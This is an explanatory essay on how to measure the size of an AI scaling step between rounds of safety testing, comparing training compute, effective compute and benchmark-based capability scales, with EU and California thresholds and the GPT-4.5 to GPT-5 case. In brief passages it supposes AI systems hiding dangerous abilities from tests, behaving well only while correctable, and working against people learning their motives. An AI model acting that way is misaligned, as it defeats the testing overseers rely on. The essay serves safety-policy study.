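# Measuring the size of an AI scaling step: by inputs or by results

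## Why the size of a scaling step has to be measured

A scaling step is the change from one AI system to the next, stronger one, between two rounds of safety testing. Leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have published plans that depend on testing keeping up with each step. To follow such a plan, a developer needs a way to measure the size of a step. An input measure counts the resources that went into the new system, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). An output measure records how much the new system's demonstrated abilities differ from the old one's.

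### How developers build and test a model

These systems are mostly large language models. Each consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers and a procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Training begins with pretraining, a long run over an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve later predictions. Researchers then measure the average error, called the loss, on text kept out of training. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower values of either mean better predictions.

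Post-training, which follows pretraining, includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. People in the field disagree a little about what this stage does. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, treats it as drawing out abilities latent in the pretrained model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A measure of pretraining captures most of a step if post-training mostly draws out existing abilities, but misses a good part of it if post-training teaches new ones. Pachocki grants that newer methods blur the line between the two phases.

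A finished model also uses computation whenever it answers or acts, and this is called inference compute. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and a longer chain often gives a better answer. The same model can therefore do more or less depending on how much inference compute the user allows.

Testers usually find out what a model can do by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions with known answers or programming problems that software checks automatically. A score depends on both the model and the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and inference compute that testers used to bring the ability out. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) accounted for this in its definition of a dangerous model, which covered any model that showed a dangerous ability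 immediately or would show it after further post-training costing less than 1 percent of the total training cost. Anthropic also warned that a model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a test of a dangerous ability that it does have.

### The case for small steps

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues for releasing weaker versions first and learning from them, so that nobody faces a situation with only one chance to get it right. If each system is only slightly stronger than one that people have already tested and used, its failures will probably resemble ones they have seen and come to light while the damage is still survivable. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) cites the moon landing as a case where people got something complicated right the first time. People generally manage this by practicing where the stakes are lower and the conditions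 are similar enough to learn from, and a tested predecessor is meant to provide that practice.

This works only if small changes in a system's inputs produce fairly small changes in its results. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, make this an explicit assumption of Google DeepMind's safety work. They call it approximate continuity, meaning that general abilities will not make large jumps while computation, data and research effort grow gradually. They searched the literature on sudden gains for cases where a model went from guessing to above 90 percent on a task in one iteration of scaling, and found only a few. They describe two, GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a task from a contest to find problems that language models handle badly. In both, training compute had grown roughly tenfold or more, though the figure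 for GPT-4 rests on outside estimates. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that the worst surprises come with the largest steps. Shah and colleagues accept some sudden gains, provided they are rare, stay within a narrow ability, and do not take the model from complete failure to reliable success in one step.

The theoretical paper *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) makes the role of step size precise. It orders a fixed set of tests by the severity of the danger each one probes. If the best system is at level *y*<sub>t</sub> and the next one reaches *y*<sub>t+1</sub>, the results below *y*<sub>t</sub> are already known, provided that old results still hold, so only the tests between the two levels give new information. The size of the step is therefore the range of untested severity levels that one round of testing has to cover.

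Developers add a safety buffer, which is the gap between the capability level at which a test gives warning and the level that is dangerous. Suppose, on a made-up scale, that the warning level is 100 and the dangerous level is 110. A model at 99 passes as safe. If the next model is 5 points stronger, it reaches 104 and sets off the warning in time. If it is 12 points stronger, it reaches 111 and is already dangerous when the warning comes. Because a model can start just below the warning level, the buffer is only reliable against steps smaller than the buffer. However, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) raises the possibility that the milder abilities meant to serve as a warning could appear at the same time as the dangerous ones. There would then be no buffer, however accurately developers measured the steps.

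In the fictional dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the pessimist raises a deeper objection, that gradual progress does not reduce the problem. He argues that most systems that seem well behaved while they are weaker than humans will behave differently once nobody can correct them, whether the transition takes a day or a decade. His opponent accepts that the risk is real but disputes that it is high. Carlsmith's essay identifies the central question better than either of them. It asks whether people can learn enough about an AI's motives in low-stakes settings, particularly if the AI is working to prevent it. Small steps cannot settle that question, but they shrink the gap between the last system people understood and the next one, which helps to the extent that the dangerous properties also change gradually.

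### "Slightly stronger" than what, and by how much

All of this depends on the word "slightly", which has no meaning until someone names a unit. Calendar time doesn't work as the unit, because AI systems that take over AI research could compress years of work into very little time. Shah and colleagues expressly assume nothing about progress per month for this reason. Version numbers don't work either, because developers choose them for marketing.

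Perplexity looks more promising, and it shows how much the apparent size of a step depends on the measure chosen. OpenAI puts the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 on its current test text, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and its recent models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 40 percent for GPT-4, and has since passed 45 percent. The first gain, of only three percentage points, separated a model that could converse fluently from one that could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning.

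In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the same curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over most of that time came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The curve may have flaws, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens along the way and may not have corrected for that. Taken at face value, though, it shows almost no change in pretraining over a period when what users could get done changed greatly. A promise to advance "only slightly" would have allowed the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 under the first measure and forbidden it under the second, and the promise didn't specify which to use.

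### Levels, steps and scales

Most existing safety rules concern levels (whether a model has crossed a threshold) rather than steps (how far it has moved from the previous model). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds for training compute, capabilities and estimated risk. All of these are levels, because the developer compares one model with one predefined value. Both levels and steps can be measured by inputs or outputs. For example, the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute, which is a level on an input measure, while a tenfold increase in compute over the previous model is a step on the same measure.

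The size of a scaling step has to be measured separately from the level a model reaches, because a developer can take a very large step and stay below every threshold, or cross one with a very small step. The level affects which safeguards a model needs now, while the size of the step affects whether last year's tests are still informative about this year's model.

A ranking is enough to tell which of two models is stronger, or whether a model has crossed a threshold. Comparing the sizes of two steps also requires equal differences to mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. A ranking doesn't guarantee this, just as the gap between first and second place in a race may be a hundredth of a second or a minute.

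Benchmark scores can rank models, but they don't establish which step between models was larger. Suppose three successive models score 50, 75 and 95 percent on a test. In percentage points, the first step (25) is larger than the second (20). But the odds of success go from 1:1 to 3:1 to 19:1, so the first step multiplies the odds by 3 and the second by more than 6. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and the test results don't determine which scale to use.

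The choice of measure can make a smooth advance look like a leap. Shah and colleagues review work by Schaeffer and others, who traced many reported leaps to scoring rules that give credit only for an exactly correct answer. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 70 to 80 to 90 percent, the share of fully correct answers rises from about 3 to 11 to 35 percent. Such leaps can still matter. Shah and colleagues also note that people often care about the complete answer (a program with one wrong token may not run), and that researchers tend to find the smooth measure only after the jump has surprised them.

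Comparisons of speed also require a scale with equal intervals. The research organization Epoch AI computes its Epoch Capabilities Index from scores on many benchmarks. Using this index, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best models' pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's own models show a similar doubling only in late 2025. These findings are meaningful only if a point gained in 2025 represents the same gain in ability as a point gained in 2023. Even then, each point may not represent the same increase in danger.

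### What the number is for

A developer might want to know the size of a scaling step for three purposes, each at a different time. The first is to set a limit before training starts. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute used to create new models grows. Such a limit requires a number that a developer can fix in advance and that outsiders can check.

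Developers can use a measure of scaling to decide when to test a model during training. Anthropic explained in 2023 that developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time, so a model can overshoot a dangerous level before anyone has tested for it. The company therefore committed to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A measure used this way has to be easy to read in the middle of a run, when the model is unfinished and not yet properly fine-tuned.

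After a scaling step, the measure records what happened. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, do this kind of work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where they test publicly available models for abilities that could speed up AI research. Such a record can be slow and expensive to produce, and it can draw on evidence that did not exist when the developer chose the size of the run.

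A measure may suit one of these purposes but not another. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute as an initial filter, because developers can know it early, and capabilities as the main trigger for safeguards, because capabilities track risk more closely.

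### Four standards for judging a measure

Predictability before training is how well a developer can state the size of a step before taking it. A company knows its compute budget in advance, but not everything the resulting model will be able to do. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks the ability it is meant to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam criticizes the validity of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Using usage data published by OpenAI and Google, he argues that the time horizon greatly overstates what models accomplish in real research work, which is messier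 than tasks a computer can grade.

Resistance to gaming matters as soon as decisions depend on the measurement. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* cites Lawrence Chan of METR as saying that AI companies implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify safety. Companies therefore have a reason to seek low scores on dangerous abilities, as well as high scores on useful ones to help sales. Scores can also be distorted without cheating, since Pachocki observes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than the rest.

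Independence from elicitation is the degree to which the measured step stays the same when testers change the prompts, tools or inference compute but not the models. Shah and colleagues worry about a case that challenges this standard, in which someone outside the company discovers a technique that needs only ordinary paid access and makes models already in use much more capable. The models' training compute has not changed, so by that measure no step has taken place, even though users now have abilities that no safety test covered.

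## Training compute as the measure

Training compute is the simplest input measure of a scaling step. The size of the step is the new model's training compute divided by the old model's. A developer can calculate training compute from decisions it makes before training starts.

### Counting the operations

For a standard language model, a short formula gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the work on each token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

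6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

A fourfold step from this model brings training compute to 2.52 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Developers tend to increase parameters and data together, because scaling laws (regularities that link compute to loss) suggest that a balanced mix makes the best use of compute. If both grow by the same factor, each doubles, to 140 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens. A tenfold step multiplies each by about 3.2.

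Total training compute is the same however the developer divides the increase between parameters and data. Keeping 70 billion parameters and quadrupling the data to 60 trillion tokens is also a fourfold step, though it probably produces a different model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list some real but unnamed models that balance parameters and data very differently. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, or 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The second model used 1.7 times as much compute, but it is probably weaker because it has less than a sixth as many parameters in which to store what it learned.

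The formula also assumes that the model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so N has to be the number of parameters used per token.

A developer can check the result against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. In its examples, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes that developers reach half of it. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 15 days to train the model with 70 billion parameters.

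The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30 percent. That margin is tolerable for checking whether a model crosses a threshold but loose for measuring the step between two models, because the errors in the two estimates can compound. If a developer reports a fourfold increase and each total may be off by 30 percent, the true increase could be from about 2.2 times to 7.4 times. The errors would partly cancel if the developer used the same method for both models.

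### The case for compute and its limits

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best available trigger for regulation. A company can estimate it in advance, because it has to plan the chips and budget for a large run anyway, and so it can tighten security before the run begins. Compute is inexpensive to count, and outsiders can check the count, since a cloud company that rents out the chips can see how many ran and for how long without access to the model or its data. Compute also tracks cost, which Heim and Koessler put at about $7 million for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $70 million for 10<sup>26</sup>, so a high threshold spares small firms. Capability tests are worse on most of these points, because they can't be run until there is a model to test, their results shift with the wording of a prompt, and a company can choose the tests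 that suit it.

Their argument about gaming is weaker for scaling steps. They point out that, for a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer that cuts compute to evade the threshold gets a less capable model. But developers nearly always change their methods from one model to the next, so this condition rarely holds across a scaling step.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is a rough measure. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They therefore use a compute threshold only as an initial filter, as Koessler's paper with Schuett and Anderljung also does. They also warned that compute would become a poorer guide if pretraining came to matter less, although they expected any such change to be gradual.

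Heim and Koessler's most contestable advice is to count only pretraining compute. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining and, except for one small robotics model, no more than about 14 percent in any case they knew of. Recounting after every round of fine-tuning would also be a burden, and researchers had fitted the scaling laws to pretraining. Heim and Koessler knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they thought it unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. They wrote this in mid-2024, a few months before reasoning models changed how developers used post-training.

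### Compute thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider (the company legally responsible for it) shows otherwise. The model with 70 billion parameters falls below this threshold, and its fourfold successor is well above it. The provider has to estimate the total before the large pretraining run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The provider can then argue, using forecasts or actual benchmark scores, that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, since compute is used to select the model and evidence about its abilities can change the outcome.

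The EU also uses training compute, an input, to measure the size of a change to a model. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model with 70 billion parameters, that limit is 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, equivalent to training the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, it instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

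The Commission chose a ratio because the same modification, measured in data, takes more compute on a larger model. A ratio also stays useful longer than a fixed number as models grow. The Commission set the threshold at one third because it expects that much training to change a model significantly, but it offers no measurements to support this. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. It also doesn't explain how to treat a series of modifications, such as two rounds of training at 30 percent each, which would fall below the threshold separately but exceed it together.

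The rule doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission considers any training that developer does after the large pretraining run to be part of the same model's life. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing its risks, and the extra compute still counts toward the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. But the developer could double a model's total compute through reinforcement learning without creating a new model, while an outsider would create one by adding 34 percent.

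The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that these guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The amendments the EU adopted in 2026 postponed other parts of the AI Act but, according to the National Law Review, left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

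California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The same figure appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's definition explicitly counts the compute the developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as well as the original run. Including this later compute can determine whether the law applies. A model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of pretraining and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> of reinforcement learning is over California's threshold, at 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If California counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler advise, the same model would be under it.

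### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

OpenAI's step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 in 2025 is a hard case for training compute as a measure. The totals are uncertain, but Epoch AI judges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely used less than its predecessor. Earlier generations of GPT had each used roughly 100 times as much as the one before.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training became more valuable. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. With the techniques behind reasoning models, tripling the small post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining budget. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining by a factor of about ten and keep the same performance, though this figure is rough, comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.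 In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old kind, so the total falls about ninefold. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5 because post-training one as large as GPT-4.5 this way would have taken more time and more experiments than competitive pressure allowed.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides an output measure for the same step, a single scale fitted to the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on this scale and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The gain of 0.56 units is about a year of progress at the paper's estimated rate for the best models, 0.55 units a year, or between 10 and 15 months given the uncertainty in that rate. GPT-4.5 had gained 0.49 units over GPT-4 (1.60) by using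 more compute. OpenAI therefore gained slightly more from the step that probably reduced training compute than from the step that increased it, and a limit on the growth of training compute would not have restricted GPT-5.

A fair objection to this comparison is that GPT-4.5 was not OpenAI's strongest model when GPT-5 came out. The company's reasoning model o3 was already at 2.51 on the high setting, only 0.14 units below GPT-5, or about three months of progress. If OpenAI had tested o3 thoroughly, the untested part of the step to GPT-5 was much smaller than 0.56 units.

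But o3 poses the same problem for compute. It is 0.91 units above GPT-4, more than a year and a half of progress, yet Epoch AI lists it among the leading models that used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. A rule that required tests at every fourfold increase in raw compute over GPT-4 would not have covered o3.

The result for GPT-5 also depends on Epoch AI counting only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Including experiments in the count would probably show GPT-5 as a step up, but their compute would be hard to assign to one model because the same experiments may have helped several.

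Epoch AI expected compute to become more informative again. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and any large increase after that would show up in the total. Epoch AI therefore guessed that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. Even if it was right, compute would still fail as a measure whenever developers found a way to improve performance with less of it, and safety testing needs a reliable measure at those times.

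### What a developer can leave out

Using training compute as the measure assumes that the developer counts it honestly and completely. A developer facing a limit on compute has a reason to count as little as possible, and the accounting rules determine how much it can omit.

The Commission's rules generally cover all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and any other training that changes its parameters. They also cover compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Such broad coverage closes the simplest loophole, which is to move work out of pretraining and report only pretraining.

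However, the developer doesn't have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Under that wording, it could avoid counting this compute by publishing the data it trains on, although competitors would then get the data too. It can also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can leave even more compute out of the count. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The parent then generates a trillion tokens of private training text, using about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens that include this text, using another 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Under the Commission's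 rules, the smaller model's total is 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because the parent's training, which used about twenty times as much, doesn't count. This may not matter much if the developer has already tested the parent, since the smaller model will usually be weaker. But if the parent was an internal model that nobody tested for danger, the smaller one could bring many of its abilities to users while its compute total suggests only a modest step.

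Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the larger model's training. Including it would close the gap, but a very small model trained on the larger model's answers would then have a total above 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would wrongly suggest that it was stronger than the larger model. No share of the larger model's compute is obviously the right one to count, because how much the smaller model learns depends on its size and on the data.

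Even when a developer counts all the compute used for reinforcement learning, the total can understate its effect because every operation gets the same weight. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of the new post-training makes up for a $180 million cut in pretraining, yet including it hardly changes the total. Under the one-third rule, an outside company that gave an older model this kind of training, using 1 percent of the model's original compute, would fall far below the threshold but might still produce a much stronger model.

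Broader accounting also makes compute harder for outsiders to check, and ease of checking was part of its appeal. A cloud company can see that 10,000 chips ran for 15 days, but usually not what they were used for. Under these rules, training counts, and so does generating private data that ends up in training, but safety tests and failed experiments with synthetic data do not. A regulator therefore needs the developer's internal records to check a total, and the developer has an incentive to describe borderline work as an experiment.

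Even the broadest count of training compute excludes inference compute. GPT-5 scored 2.65 at its high reasoning setting, and the extra reasoning adds nothing to its training compute. A regulator could limit inference separately, but a developer can't know before training how much compute its users will use on each task.

Training compute also fails to capture better methods. If a developer discovers a more efficient way to train and uses it in a run of the same size, the measure shows no step. The Commission excludes the experiments that led to the discovery because, in its view, they improve the model only through what people learned from them. Including them wouldn't help much, since the amount of compute used in research doesn't reliably indicate how much the research discovers. Measuring a better method's contribution requires comparing the performance of models trained with and without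 it, which means measuring results as well as inputs.

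## Effective compute

Effective compute measures better methods and additional chips in the same unit. To find it, a developer measures a new model's performance and works out how much training compute a fixed older method, the baseline, would have needed to match it. If a model used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the baseline would have needed 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the better method accounts for a factor of 3. The size of a scaling step is the new model's effective compute divided by the old model's. A discovery that makes training three times as efficient therefore counts as a threefold step even if the developer adds no chips.

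### Anthropic's definitions

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. The company planned to estimate it by tracking the model's capabilities, for example through its loss on a test set.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines effective compute more exactly. A K-fold increase means that a pretrained model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times its training compute. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, related to the dangers it tests for.

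Both definitions express effective compute in units of input but derive it from performance. The developer trains models of increasing size with the baseline method and plots their loss against their compute. It then measures the new model's loss and finds the point on the baseline curve with the same loss. The compute at that point is the new model's effective compute.

Effective compute is therefore a mixed measure, and it lacks some of the advantages of raw compute. A developer can forecast it before training but can't measure it until there is a model to test, and an outsider can't calculate it from chip records. It also depends on the test. A model trained on a lot of code will probably show a larger step on code than on general text, so the size of the measured step depends partly on the weights in Anthropic's mix.

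The 2025 definition is also narrower than the 2023 one, because it covers only what shows up in a pretrained model. Anthropic had no metric for the effect of later fine-tuning, prompting and tools, so it measured their progress in calendar time and treated six months of such improvements as a reason to test again. It called effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric. The policy doesn't name the baseline, but in context it seems to be the last model that Anthropic tested comprehensively. If so, the baseline moves forward with each round of testing.

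### Compute-equivalent gain

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to grow to match the new method's performance. Researchers usually report it as a single number, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with compute C/f(C). For example, if the old method uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, then f(10<sup>24</sup>) = 4.

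If f is constant, one multiplier is enough. A developer who finds that the new method is four times as efficient as the old one on small models can apply the same factor to a run a million times larger. If f changes with C, the factor measured on small models is correct only for small models.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design for language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the results of each:

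loss − 1.9 = A × C<sup>−α</sup>

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant for each design, and α describes how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. They found α = 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

At an avoidable loss of 3.4, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a stricter threshold of 2.5, it was 29 times as efficient. The difference comes from the exponents. To get from 3.4 to 2.5, the LSTM needs (3.4/2.5)<sup>1/0.067</sup>, or about 98 times as much compute, while the Transformer needs (3.4/2.5)<sup>1/0.093</sup>, or about 27 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 3.6, from 7.9 to roughly 29, even though neither design changed.

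Most later improvements behaved differently. The team built an older-style Transformer by undoing four changes researchers had made since 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so a single multiplier is a fair approximation for those changes.

The gain from changing how developers divide compute between parameters and data grows with scale. Guidance from 2020 was to put most additional compute into parameters, and revised guidance from 2022 was to increase parameters and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from following the newer guidance. The gain is almost nothing at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a factor of about 1.2 at 10<sup>20</sup> and about 3.7 at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Researchers who compared the two rules only on small models would have had little reason to switch.

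### Adding up separate improvements

Developers usually change many things between one model and the next. Measuring each improvement separately and multiplying the gains can overstate the size of the step considerably.

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments, changing or removing one component of a model at a time and recording how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. The components included the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's numbers) and the way the model represents word order. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from moving from the LSTM to the Transformer, gives a predicted combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain from making all the changes together was 7.9 times. One likely reason is that some improvements fix the same problem, so the second adds less once the first is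 in place.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, studied training data as well as model design. They took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with combinations of the two. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, replacing the oldest data with the newest had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and replacing the oldest model recipe with the newest had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. The product of these factors is about 44, but they estimate a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 times over six years.

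Patel and Han describe the data and model gains as mostly independent, because adding one effect for data and one for the model explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. But it doesn't follow from additive effects on scores that the compute multipliers can be multiplied.

Their study also shows how much the result can depend on the test. Loss on a fixed text is a poor way to compare training datasets, since a model tends to do better on text that resembles its training data. Patel and Han therefore used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and they expect tests of coding or problem solving to give very different multipliers. In one case, even the direction of the change depended on the test. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the recipe for a model called NeoX did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe on the benchmarks but better on loss measured on held-out text.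 The reversal may be due to noise in the benchmark scores, as they suggest.

### The choice of baseline

If f is not constant, the size of a scaling step depends on the baseline. Suppose two modern Transformers are built the same way, but the second used four times as much compute. The step in effective compute is fourfold if the baseline is a Transformer of the same kind, but 4<sup>0.093/0.067</sup>, or nearly sevenfold, if the baseline is the LSTM, because the LSTM needs a larger increase in compute to improve its loss by the same amount.

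Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about rates of progress. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that developers train with more compute each year, without discovering any new method. The method's efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM. But it is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, so there is no growth by that comparison.

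The figure of zero progress against the ordinary Transformer depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, challenges this assumption by citing two studies in which the advantage grows with scale. One puts it at 7 times at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and the other at 20 times at 10<sup>20</sup>. These estimates are far apart, but if either is roughly right, progress against the ordinary Transformer is above zero. Either way, the measured progress still depends on the choice of baseline.

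No developer would use an LSTM as its baseline today, and the distortion is much smaller for recent methods. With the old-fashioned Transformer as the baseline, the fourfold step in the example becomes about 4.3-fold. A company can therefore limit the distortion by using a recent baseline and updating it regularly, which is probably what Anthropic intended. But each update changes the unit, which makes long-run totals harder to interpret.

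The experiments directly measured the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM at small scale, but the total efficiency gain for 2023 is an extrapolation. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs were no larger. Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, tens of thousands of times more compute than their largest models used, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM by 2023. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while holding the curve fixed at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, this total ranged from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent far less effort on scaling them.

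### Converting a capability score into effective compute

Outsiders can't usually see a company's loss curves, but they can see benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues use their single capability scale to relate performance to training compute:

C = k log F + b

C now stands for the model's capability score rather than compute, F is its training compute, and the logarithm is natural. The slope k is how much the score rises when compute grows with the same method. The constant b represents the quality of the method, since a model with a higher b reaches the same score with less compute.

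To separate the two, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They had enough data for three families of Meta's open LLaMA models, with four models in each. The estimates of k were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, and their mean was 0.168. At that value, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units.

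They then held k at 0.168 and calculated b for the leading models. b rose by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very uncertain. The yearly factor is about 4 with the k from LLaMA 2 and about 20 with the k from LLaMA 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

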